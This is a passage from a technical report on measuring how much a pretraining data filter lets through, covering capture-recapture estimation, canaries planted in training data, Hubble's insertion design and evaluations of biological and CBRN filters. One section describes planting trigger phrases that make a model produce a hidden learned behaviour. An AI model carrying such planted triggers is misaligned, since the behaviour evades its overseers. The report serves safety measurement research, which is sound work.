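Biologists have studied tag loss in detail. *Accounting for Tag Loss and Its Uncertainty in a Mark–recapture Study* explains that tag loss tends to make estimates for a closed population too high and their stated uncertainty too small. *Tag loss can bias Jolly-Seber capture-recapture estimates* (2003) simulated a related method for populations that gain and lose members, and found a severe upward bias in most of the simulations.

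Researchers usually deal with tag loss by giving each animal two tags. They can then estimate how often tags come off from the animals that turn up with only one. If each tag had a 10 percent chance of falling off, independently of the other, only 1 percent of the animals would lose both. A canary document could lose its mark if a later processing step rewrote it so heavily that the developer no longer recognized it. If the filter had removed that document, the developer would count too few removals and overestimate how much real material remained.

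Identification errors can raise or lower the estimate. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) distinguishes false links, which join records of two different people, from missed links, which fail to join two records of the same person. False links lower the estimate by making the overlap between two lists too large, and missed links raise it by making the overlap too small.

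Entries that correspond to nothing real also raise the estimate. When biologists identify animals from DNA samples, a reading error can create a "ghost" that never turns up again. Takamatsu and colleagues measured the same effect in the Lean proof, where they had a complete list of 74,660 uses across files in a random sample of 1,000 modules. The text search proposed 14,704 uses, of which 12,025 were real. Treating the two lists as two catches gives

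$$\frac{74{,}660 \times 14{,}704}{12{,}025} \approx 91{,}300,$$

which is 1.22 times the true number. A more careful search, 87.4 percent of whose proposals were correct, gave 1.14 times the true number.

These ratios follow from the algebra. When one list is complete, the estimate divided by the truth equals the number of proposals divided by the number of correct ones. The share of real uses that the search missed cancels out, so a search that found only 16 percent of them still gave an estimate within 22 percent of the truth. The same arithmetic applies to documents that a data filter removes by mistake. If a tenth of the 45,000 supposed beekeeping texts were about something else, the estimated total would be about 11 percent too high.

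### The record in software testing

Software engineers have tried both planting bugs and comparing inspectors, and have had trouble with each. According to Briand and colleagues, Musa and coauthors argued in 1984 that planting bugs gives inaccurate estimates because it is so difficult to make bugs that resemble natural ones. They thought planted bugs were much easier to find, which would make the estimated number of natural bugs too low.

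Andrews, a computer scientist, later found the opposite: faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, which would make the estimate too high. Faults that a program generated by making small changes to the code were similar to real ones. These results and the Pascal experiment, in which planted faults could be arbitrarily hard to locate, suggest that the bias depends on who makes the faults and how, so no fixed correction would suit every case.

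Comparing what different inspectors find avoids the need to plant bugs, but the estimates are usually too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) attributes this to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet. In the experiment, inspectors read a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar mistakes. The researchers then split the mistakes into two classes by how many inspectors had found each one, and estimated each class separately. Setting the dividing line at 40 percent of the inspectors improved the estimate, but it was still too low. Putting the mistakes found by only one inspector in their own class made it too high.

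Briand and colleagues ran a larger test on eight requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Each document had between 15 and 29 known defects, and six to eight professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected it. The experimenters had put back genuine defects, some of them mistakes made by the documents' writers and others found in later development. This method largely solves the problem of making planted defects resemble real ones, but it doesn't help someone who needs the planted items to be harmless.

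For each document, the researchers formed every possible team of two to six inspectors and compared the teams' estimates with the known number of defects. With two inspectors, the median estimate was 36 to 52 percent too low, depending on which of three common estimators they used. With three inspectors, it was 28 to 34 percent too low. They considered an error of more than 20 percent too large for practical use and advised against using the method with fewer than four inspectors.

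### How much better models help

The main counterargument is that the poor results come from simple formulas and small teams. In Briand and colleagues' test, the average bias with four inspectors fell from 30 percent for the simplest model to as little as 17 percent for models that allow for some defects being harder to find than others. With five inspectors, it fell from 27 percent to as little as 14 percent. Allowing for differences between inspectors helped much less, perhaps because all of them were experienced.

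For most purposes Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator called the jackknife. If $k$ inspectors have found $D$ different defects, of which $f_1$ were found by one inspector only, its simplest version is

$$\hat N = D + \frac{k-1}{k}\,f_1.$$

Like the Good-Turing estimate, this formula relies on the number of items that turn up only once. For the program with 50 easy and 50 hard bugs, the jackknife gives 68 with two testers, compared with 61 from the Lincoln-Petersen formula. Four testers would find about 67 different bugs, some 15 of them only once, which would raise the jackknife estimate to 78. That is a clear improvement, but it still misses more than a fifth of the bugs because the hard ones turn up too rarely to leave much evidence in the counts.

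Other estimators come closer on average but are less stable. *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* (Chao, 1987) proposed one for populations whose members differ in how easy they are to catch. In Briand and colleagues' test, Chao's estimators had some of the smallest typical errors but occasionally gave results that were far too high, especially with few inspectors. The follow-up paper, *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, reports that even the model that performed best in that test sometimes produced extreme outliers.

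Briand and colleagues also tried to correct each estimate using the typical error on the other documents. With two inspectors, the jackknife estimate was about 52 percent too low, so the correction roughly doubled it. This also magnified the random errors, raising the variance by a factor of 3.7. The corrected estimates were right on average but not for individual documents. They were usually still too low where the original had been far too low, and too high where it had been nearly right. A developer who measured the gap between canaries and real text in one subject and used it to correct estimates in another could have the same problem.

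Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations up to then had recommended the jackknife. They also found that most of the research consisted of evaluations, and that the field needed more experience using the method in practice.

### Model judges that make the same mistakes

Researchers have recently begun to apply capture-recapture to the output of AI systems. In 2026 Parit Kansal used it to count label errors (wrong answers in a dataset's answer key), with several language models as the searchers. Theodoro (2026) reports in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that Kansal's intervals were valid but so wide that the method did no better than a raw count of the errors.

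Other work on model judges shows why more of them may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened less than once. The paper expresses the overlap as an effective number of independent judges,

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho},$$

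where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above $1/\bar\rho$, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten other models, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families or prompts did not get rid of the shared errors.

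Models can also miss the same things because of the text they are given. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examined four AI systems that searched company filings for the financial thresholds in debt agreements. In a sample of 220 filings where all four had found none, other models read the complete text and found a threshold in 16. In none of the 16 had the four systems been given the clause and overlooked it. Two data filters that relied on the same list of terms could likewise miss the same material, and the overlap between them would make both look more thorough than they were.

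### Counting actions missing from incomplete logs

Theodoro's own November 2026 study shows how an estimate can fail without any visible sign. It concerns AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Logs of their actions can be incomplete, and Theodoro tested whether the overlap between several logs shows how many actions are missing from all of them.

The first experiments used three records of the same work: the log of the agent's own software, the log of a gateway that its requests passed through, and a comparison showing what had changed in the system by the end. An action can appear in any combination of these records, or in none. That makes eight possibilities, but the investigator can count only seven, because actions missing from all three records are unseen. A standard model for such data also has seven terms: one for the overall level, one for each record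 and one for each pair of records. Fitting it uses all seven counts, so the investigator can't check for a dependence among all three records at once and has to assume that there is none.

The original records were complete, so the true number of actions was known. Theodoro deleted entries in a simulation, calculated a 95 percent interval from what was left, and repeated this many times. When each entry was deleted independently of the others, the interval contained the true number in 95.2 percent of the repetitions.

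The result was very different when Theodoro made loss depend on the kind of action, raising the loss rate in the logs for actions that the final comparison could not show. With a tenth more loss for these actions, the share of intervals containing the true value fell to 0.647, and with a fifth more it fell to 0.187. The intervals were barely wider than before, so nothing in the output showed how often they missed the true value. Canary estimates would have a similar problem if the filter tended to miss the same kinds of documents that canaries fail to imitate.

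Losing entries in blocks of 12 consecutive actions reduced the share to 0.559. The entries were no longer independent evidence, so the interval was too narrow for the information they contained. When Theodoro repeated the simulation with intervals widened according to how much the results varied between work sessions, the share returned to 0.952. These intervals were two and a half to three times as wide. Planted facts that appear together in one document might also survive or disappear together, in which case 200 such canaries would carry less information than 200 independent ones.

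Theodoro then ran a live test in which real logging software lost the records. Two relays forwarded the logs, and they went down together for 15 to 45 seconds. Of 300 planned runs, 277 met the study's technical requirements, each with between 316 and 353 actions. An estimate from the two kinds of log that passed through the relays was on average 54 actions too low, and its interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. Both logs had lost entries in the same outage, so their overlap was a poor guide to what was missing.

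Adding the comparison of the system's final state, which did not depend on the relays, raised this to 269 runs, or 269 out of 300 if the 23 excluded runs count as failures. The estimate worked because 59.6 percent of the actions missing from both logs were visible in the final state, close to the 60.4 percent for the rest. Theodoro could check this only because there was a separate, complete record, which someone who needed the estimate would not have.

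One alternative is to set a limit on how much dependence to allow for and widen the interval to match. Theodoro tried this on the same 277 runs, measuring dependence by the odds ratio between the combined logs and the final state, which is 1 if they are independent. An interval that assumed independence contained the true value in 250 runs and was 24 actions wide on average. Allowing an odds ratio of up to 1.5 raised this to 271 runs and the average width to 40 actions. Allowing up to 2 raised the average width to 57 actions but covered no more runs. Theodoro chose these limits after seeing the results. In a real application, the limit would have to be based on knowledge of how the records lose entries, because it cannot be estimated from the counts.

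## How are canaries planted in training data and read back from a model?

Language-model canaries come from privacy research. A model trained on private emails might complete one user's sentence with another user's secret, and its developers can't test for this directly because they don't know which secrets the emails contain. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, solved this problem by adding made-up secrets, called canaries, to the training data.

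In its first experiment, *The Secret Sharer* added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the text. Given the beginning of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model supplied the rest. The model was much too small to store the whole text word for word.

They developed this into a general test. The tester writes a sentence with a gap, such as "The random number is ___", fills the gap with a random number, and inserts the sentence into the training data a chosen number of times. After training the model in the usual way, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to the inserted sentence.

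That probability means little on its own. A model of English gives a familiar nursery rhyme a higher probability than four unrelated words, even if only the unrelated words were in its training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore compared the canary with sentences that differed from it only in the number. The number had nine digits, so there were a billion such sentences. The model ranked the inserted one first, followed by slight variations of it. Since the number was random, only its presence in the training data could explain the ranking.

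### The exposure score

Carlini and colleagues summarize the ranking in a score called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidates that could have filled the gap, and the rank is the canary's position when the tester sorts all candidates from most to least probable.

Exposure measures how much the model reduces the number of guesses needed to find a code. Guessing a four-digit code at random takes about 5,000 attempts on average, while trying codes in the model's order takes as many attempts as the code's rank. Exposure is the base-2 logarithm of the first number divided by the second, plus a constant added for convenience, so each additional point halves the number of guesses needed with the model.

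The table shows this calculation for 10,000 four-digit codes. The last column gives the chance that a code would rank at least this high if the model had learned nothing about it.

| Rank of the inserted code | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.97 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 6.64 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.32 | 10% |
| 2,500 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 50% |
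| 10,000 | 0 | 100% |

Researchers still use the score. *Unmasking the Secret Code*, by a team at OpenAI, ranks canaries among these 10,000 codes. It separately measures whether the model writes out the code, because the model may not output even the top-ranked code. Models usually write one piece of text at a time, and the most probable first digit may not be the first digit of the most probable code. In the billion-number example, the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the canary began with 2.

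Exposure scores from different studies can't be compared directly, because the maximum score depends on the number of candidates: it is 13.29 for four-digit codes and about 30 for nine-digit numbers. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) compares each canary with 256 new ones, so its scores can't exceed 8. A four-digit code with an exposure of 8 would rank about 39th among the 10,000 possible codes.

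Ranking every candidate is impractical when there are very many. The tester can instead rank the canary within a random sample, but learns little about its overall rank if the canary outranks the whole sample. For such cases, Carlini and colleagues fitted a slightly lopsided bell curve to the candidates' scores and used it to estimate how many candidates would rank above the canary.

They also applied the test to Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests how to finish sentences in emails. Its model learned from the emails of millions of users. The researchers inserted phrases of random words between 1 and 10,000 times and trained the model on a billion word sequences. They could not measure any memorization of the rarest phrases. A phrase inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, meaning it was about a thousand times as likely as a comparable phrase but still far too unlikely for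 anyone to extract. Researchers have since used the score on other kinds of data. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), a study of models that predict people's movements, credits it with influencing how companies audit their products.

### What random guessing would score

A model that has learned nothing about the canaries still gives them positive exposure scores. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, therefore advises researchers to compare their results with what random guessing would produce. If the canaries' ranks are random, their median exposure is about 1 and a quarter of them score 2 or more. Jagielski prefers the median to the mean because a few canaries get very high scores by chance, which raises the mean to $1/\ln 2 \approx 1.44$.

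A count of surviving canaries can include some that score high by chance. A canary the model has never seen has a probability of about $2^{-e}$ of reaching an exposure of at least $e$. If a developer plants 200 random codes and counts each one with an exposure of at least 3 as a survivor, a model that had never seen any of them would appear to retain about 25. Raising the threshold to 8 brings the expected number of false survivors below one, but the developer would miss canaries that the model retained more weakly.

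Jagielski also shows how exposure relates to membership inference, which means guessing whether a given text was in a model's training data. A simple rule is to guess "yes" for every text that scores better than the median canary. This rule catches half the canaries, and the median exposure gives its rate of false alarms. If the median exposure is 6, the rule wrongly accepts about one in $2^6$, or 64, of the texts that nobody inserted.

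A further recommendation is to calibrate the scores by correcting them for how predictable each text was to begin with. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) does this for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller collection of text. It compares the probability the model gives each canary before and after fine-tuning.

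### Random strings and rare tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The simplest canary is a string of random tokens. Another kind uses tokens that hardly ever occur in the training data, and a third is text that a language model writes with the randomness of its word choice turned up.

Mitchell and colleagues compared such canaries by fine-tuning a 12-billion-parameter model on Enron emails. They made 6,000 canaries of each kind, inserted half and held back the rest. Canaries written by a model at high randomness were the easiest to distinguish from those held back. Strings of random tokens were harder to distinguish unless the training data contained 30 copies of each. When the model instead had to complete a canary from its beginning, moderately random text worked best.

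Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a model from scratch and got a different order. The model memorized canaries made of rare tokens best, then model-written ones, then random tokens. Mitchell and colleagues had adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and they suggest that this kind of fine-tuning may be unable to learn very unusual text. Which canaries survive best therefore depends on the training method and the test, so the survival rate for one kind of canary is not a general property of the model.

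A random string is useful because the model could not have learned it from anything else in the data. But testing for the string shows only whether the model has stored an exact sequence, which is not the same as knowing a fact.

Unusual strings are hard to find by ordinary questioning. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) explains that models memorize improbable text more readily but seldom reproduce it in normal use, because they tend to generate probable text. A tester who sees only the model's answers, not its probabilities, could easily conclude that such a canary is gone.

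A random string also can't test a data filter on its own. A filter that looks for biological terms wouldn't normally remove a string of digits, so the string would have to be part of a document about biology. The filter would then keep or remove the document based on its biological content, and the string would only help the developer recognize the document afterwards.

### Invented facts and biographies

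An invented fact is closer to what a developer wants to measure, because the tester can ask about it in new words. But it is hard to make sure that the model can't answer correctly without having learned the fact.

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent 100 events and write about each one as news, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. The model also wrote questions and answers based on these documents. The researchers then asked the same model each question without the document. Their multiple-choice tests included only the questions it couldn't answer.

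Researchers trained several existing models on a mixture of 5 percent fictional documents and 95 percent ordinary web text. The models got better at the multiple-choice questions, while a model trained on web text alone did not. However, their scores rose almost as much on questions about events left out of the training data. Part of the improvement must therefore have come from learning what such fictional documents are usually like. Counting every correct answer as a surviving fact would overestimate the number of surviving facts, even after checking that the models could not answer the questions before this training.

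The way a document presents a fact also affects what a model learns from it. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on structured lists of the facts, the models memorized the lists very quickly but improved least on the questions. A test of exact wording would therefore have shown these canaries surviving much better than a test of knowledge would.

Some canaries state a falsehood about the real world. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used the claim that the sun rises in the west, but put it in a model's instructions rather than its training data. In training data, many true statements would contradict such a claim. A fact about an invented person isn't contradicted by other texts, but it isn't supported by them either, so a model can't infer it from hints as it sometimes can a real fact.

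### Triggers

A trigger is the easiest canary to read back, since the tester only has to enter it and see whether the planted response appears. One of the triggers that Bordt and Pawelczyk planted made the model repeat the text it had been given. They measured the effect by comparing how much of that text the model repeated with and without the trigger. The trigger worked even in a model with only 179 million parameters.

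The test needs no access to the model's probabilities, and the response is unlikely to occur by accident if the trigger is unusual enough. But a surviving response shows only that the model has kept a learned behavior, not that it has kept knowledge of a subject. The model may still have kept every fact in the same documents even if the response disappears.

### How Hubble inserts texts

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a collection of open language models for studying memorization, has the fullest public design for planting text in training data. Its eight main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each combination of model size and token count has a standard model and a "perturbed" one, trained in the same way except that its data contains inserted texts.

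The inserted texts include passages from books and Wikipedia, court records, chats, test questions and biographies of invented people. Many are real texts, so they aren't canaries in the strict sense, but the method would be the same. To make the biographies plausible, the researchers drew a nationality at random and then chose a name, birthplace and university to match it. They drew the birth date, email address and identification number at random.

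They then randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer repetition levels for small collections. When repetition occurs naturally, researchers can't easily tell whether a model remembers a sentence because it appeared often or because it is simple. Random assignment removes this problem, since simple sentences are as likely to get one copy as 256.

For every text with 256 copies, there are about 2 with 64 copies, 5 with 16, 10 with 4, 10 with 1, and 28 with none. The texts with 256 copies are therefore only about 2% of all the texts but account for about half of the copies. The researchers made the groups with few copies larger because results for weakly memorized texts vary more. They aimed for over 1,000 texts with no copies and over 1,000 with one copy.

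These counts would be wrong if the web data already contained some of the texts, because a text assigned one copy would then have two. Wei and colleagues therefore searched the data for the texts before inserting them. For a text of more than 40 tokens, they looked for overlapping pieces half as long as the text and removed the documents with matches. Very short texts match many documents by coincidence, so they dropped those texts and kept the documents. They removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002 percent of the data. The search covers only exact wording, so it could miss a document that states the same fact differently.

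The models were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, each made up of documents placed end to end with a marker between them. To add a copy to the training data, the researchers picked a sequence at random, inserted the text between two documents with markers around it, and cut the sequence back to its original length. They put at most one text in each sequence and never split a text across two, although ordinary documents can be split this way. This may make the inserted texts slightly easier to learn.

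The copies total 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08 percent of the smaller dataset and 0.016 percent of the larger one. Because they are scattered, they affect 1.67 percent of the sequences in the smaller dataset. Earlier research found that models can become noticeably worse when more than 3 percent of their data is repeated text. Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability in the perturbed models.

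Hubble added its texts to the training data after all filtering, so the design measures what a model learns from documents that reach it and does not test what a filter lets through.

### How Hubble reads the texts back

Wei and colleagues test for memorization in three ways. They measure the probability the model assigns to an inserted text, have it choose between the true version and alternatives, or ask it to continue the text from a given beginning. They describe the results as lower limits on what the model has memorized, since a better test might find more.

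The prompts for the biographies also varied in how much context they gave the model. A prompt asking for a person's university could include the rest of the biography or only the person's name. With the most context, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset was almost always right when the training data contained 16 copies of the biography. With only the name, it did much worse. It also remembered some details, such as occupations and email addresses, differently from others in the same biography, so a model can retain some facts from a planted document and not others.

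Using the name alone is closer to how someone would ask about a real fact. In further runs, the researchers replaced identical copies of each biography with different paraphrases. At high numbers of copies, the larger model trained on paraphrases did better on the name-only questions than the one trained on identical copies. A developer who wants planted facts to resemble ordinary knowledge would have reason to vary the wording.

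### Why texts with no copies matter

About half the texts in Hubble's scheme never appear in the training data. They show how often a model gets the right answer without having seen the text. A model can guess correctly quite often. For example, a person born in Arizona is probably American.

Suppose a model picks the correct university for 20 percent of the people with no biography in the training data and 30 percent of those whose biography appears once. The usual correction for guessing, with 20 percent as the guessing rate, gives $(0.30 - 0.20)/(1 - 0.20)$, so the model has learned about 12.5 percent of the facts in the second group. Without the first group, the estimate would have been 30 percent. The comparison is fair because random assignment keeps the two groups from differing systematically. Held-back canaries and the left-out events in *FictionalQA* also provide a baseline for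 guessing.

The standard models provide a second comparison. Neither they nor the perturbed models saw the texts assigned zero copies, so any difference between their answers on those texts must come from the other inserted texts or from chance variation in training. Wei and colleagues found small improvements on some sets of test questions and worse results on others, including one about which noun a pronoun refers to. When such side effects occur, unseen texts in the same model are the better baseline because the side effects apply to them too. Researchers can also use the unseen texts to test membership inference and to check whether unlearning damages more than its target.

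A model trained on 16 copies of one text and 256 of another might learn each text differently than it would if the other were absent. To check this, the team trained three more models with 1 billion parameters, one with only the texts related to copyright, one with only those related to privacy, and one with only those related to test questions. The results closely matched those of the model trained on all three types. In further runs, the team varied when the texts appeared during training.

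### Many experiments in one training run

Hubble took about 200,000 GPU hours. To use less computing, Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten experiments into a single training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, and trained three models of other sizes. The experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8 percent of the data, a much larger share than in Hubble. They included canary strings, facts about invented entities, triggers and leaked test questions.

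For the invented facts, the researchers adjusted the number of copies during training. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured how probable the model considered the facts and raised or lowered their frequency in the remaining data. By the end, the average probability was 0.05, below the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25 percent of the questions about the facts correctly. A developer preparing an unlearning test could use a similar procedure beforehand to control how strongly the model learns the planted facts.

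The ten experiments had little effect on the model as a whole. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, it got 55.15 percent right, compared with 55.51 percent for the original model at the same stage. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and reproduced their main findings.

One experiment may still have changed the result of another. Testing this directly would mean training a new model for every combination of experiments, which the researchers wanted to avoid. Instead, they took a partly trained copy of the original model and trained it briefly, replacing about 1 percent of the data with material from one experiment. They then measured the outcomes of all the experiments, repeated the process from the same copy for each of the other experiments, and finally inserted all the material at once.

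The results form a grid, with a row for each experiment's material and a column for each outcome. If the experiments are independent, only the diagonal entries, where the material and the outcome belong to the same experiment, should differ clearly from zero. To check that the method could detect a known connection, Bordt and Pawelczyk first applied it to standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised the score on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. In their own experiments, the effects of each experiment's material on the other outcomes were all small and statistically insignificant. Inserting all the material together gave much the same results as inserting each experiment's material alone.

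A short run can't rule out effects that build up over a full training run, and the method was unsuitable for one of the ten experiments, which was about memorizing exact text. Because the method compares whole experiments, it also doesn't show whether canaries within one experiment affect each other, as they did in the fine-tuning experiments of *Unmasking the Secret Code*. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behavior. That caution would also apply to hundreds of planted facts about a single subject, as in the beekeeping example.

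## What is known about how much a data filter lets through?

To estimate a filter's recall, developers have people or a stronger model label a sample of documents as inside or outside the target domain, then run the filter on that sample. The same test also measures precision, which is the share of removed documents that belong to the target domain. Lowering the threshold for removing documents raises recall but usually lowers precision.

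Many studies report only a combination of the two, the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Since precision can't exceed 1, recall must be at least $F_1/(2-F_1)$. A score of 0.94 therefore fits any recall from 89 to 100 percent. The filter might miss nothing, or one target document in nine.

O'Brien and colleagues reported that their list of 6,178 biological terms caught 98.2 percent of about 10,800 target documents, with a precision of 44 percent. If those documents were a random sample of the target text on the web, the list would miss between 1.5 and 2 percent of that text.

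The target documents used to test the list included 2,444 scientific papers from the same collection that supplied its terms. Another 7,338 were rewritten versions of those papers, three for each, in the style of a lecture, an exam or an article. The remaining 1,027 came from the web, but the researchers had picked them from documents that the list had already flagged, so it was bound to catch them, and the published percentages imply that it caught every one. Without a random sample of target documents from the web, the test can't measure how often the list misses them. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their labelled documents are almost all scientific papers, and that relevant knowledge could also appear in other forms, such as news articles.

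*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary science questions, and a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 on these documents, but it took too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used a much smaller one with a score of 0.94. They also read samples of the real text it flagged and found that the flags were correct, which is evidence of its precision but not of how many harmful documents it missed.

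### Why rare documents are hard to count

A more direct check is to read a random sample of what the filter kept. If the target domain is rare, this takes a lot of reading. Suppose the corpus in the beekeeping example has 100 million documents, and the filter removed 45,000 of the 50,000 texts on beekeeping. The 5,000 it missed make up about one in 20,000 of the remaining documents. Someone who reads a random 10,000 of the remaining documents has a 61 percent chance of finding no beekeeping texts.

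If a reader checked about 10,000 documents that had passed the filter and found none that were hazardous, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence that no more than roughly 3 in 10,000 passed documents are hazardous. But among 100 million passed documents, that rate would mean 30,000 missed texts, so the filter's recall could be anywhere between 60 and 100 percent. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the reader would have to check two million documents to find about 100 missed texts.

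A labelled test set avoids this problem because it contains many target documents (about 36 percent in O'Brien and colleagues' test). But someone has to find those documents first, and the ones that are hard to find are probably the ones a filter misses. Planting documents, as in seeding, would provide known target documents without a search, but only of the kinds the developer thought to write.

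Precision measured on such a test set doesn't apply to the corpus either. A filter that catches 98 percent of target documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others has a precision of 98 percent if 36 percent of documents are on target. If only one in 2,000 is, as in the beekeeping corpus, the same error rates give a precision of about 5 percent, and the F1 score falls from 0.98 to 0.09.

### When the better-scoring filter does worse

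Chen and colleagues added their best-scoring classifier as a second step after the smaller one. The trained model's score on the hazardous questions rose slightly as a result, when it should have fallen. They suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones they had tested the classifiers on.

Rathi and Radford found a similar mismatch when they compared filtering whole documents with filtering single tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On web text, their document classifier had an F1 score of 0.941 and their token classifier 0.894. They then calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest models, an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the compute used to train the document-filtered model,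 but less than 1/7,000 of that used with the most thorough kind of token filtering.

The two F1 scores are not comparable because one is computed over documents and the other over tokens. A document classifier's score doesn't reflect the medical snippets it leaves in other articles.

The token classifier also disagreed with its reference labels about 11 percent of the time. That figure includes harmless tokens that the classifier wrongly flagged, so it is not a miss rate. Rathi and Radford describe the labels themselves as noisy. To make them, they used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features, then marked tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features, along with some of their neighbors. They also point out that the classifier looks for tokens related to medical knowledge, which may not be the ones that contribute most to a model's medical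 ability.

### What the trained models show

Researchers can also train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, and compare what they know. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Random guessing gives 25 percent, so the filter removed

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} \approx \frac{1}{3}$$

of the score above chance. They had chosen a threshold at which the model showed no significant loss on harmless tests.

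The filter may have let through fewer than two thirds of the hazardous documents, because a few missed documents can teach a model many facts, and some of the correct answers may have come from guessing or general science. The synthetic harmful documents are also based on WMDP questions, so neither the test of the classifier nor the test of the model covers hazardous topics outside that benchmark.

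O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final phase with more scientific text. They filtered the data for each phase either with the list of terms alone or with the list followed by a classifier, which lets some of the flagged documents back in. They then tested the models on the set of 868 multiple-choice questions that are harder to guess. In a second test, they hid the choices and checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability.

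| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | Multiple choice | Choices hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Terms | Terms | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Terms | Terms and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms | 36.8% | 25.2% |

When the filter used only the list of terms in both phases, the model kept 58 percent of its above-chance score on the multiple-choice questions, but none of it when the choices were hidden. The researchers speculate that models learn general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which would make the test with hidden choices the better guide. Even a model that scores at chance could know a few percent of the answers, because with 1,076 questions, sampling error alone is about 2.6 percentage points either way.

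The scores also can't show which filter let more through. In the final phase, the list alone removed 9.4 percent of documents and the list with the classifier removed only 5 percent, but the filtered models' scores differ by less than three points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Further training gives another indication of how much a filter let through. A model that has only learned to hide what it knows should regain that knowledge after a little training on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, in 10,000 steps. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either. Shilov and colleagues saw a similar difference in a small model trained on Wikipedia, which needed at least 85 million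 tokens to regain its knowledge of biology after filtering, but only 13 million after unlearning.

However, slow relearning is limited evidence that a filter kept the target text out. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. Rewriting some of the unfiltered model's parameters, without changing its outputs, made it slower to retrain than the filtered model, even though it had seen all the target text. How well filtering withstands further training may also depend on the kind of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that, for models trained on protein sequences, further training could undo filtering with relatively little compute.

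*Removing Information Content* also points out that safe data can support a harmful task even after a filter has removed every harmful sample, so knowledge in a filtered model doesn't have to come from documents the filter missed. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), whether dangerous abilities emerge in practice from text that filters approve is an open question.

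Some evidence comes from image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained them on collections from which a filter had removed everything it labelled unsafe, and they still produced unsafe images. Only 1.0 percent of the 7.85 million images in the main collection were unsafe by a majority verdict. The study concludes that these missed images can't explain the result, and that the models were probably combining elements of safe images. Language models can also piece facts together from harmless text, so their scores don't measure what the filter missed.

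### Leaving target text in on purpose

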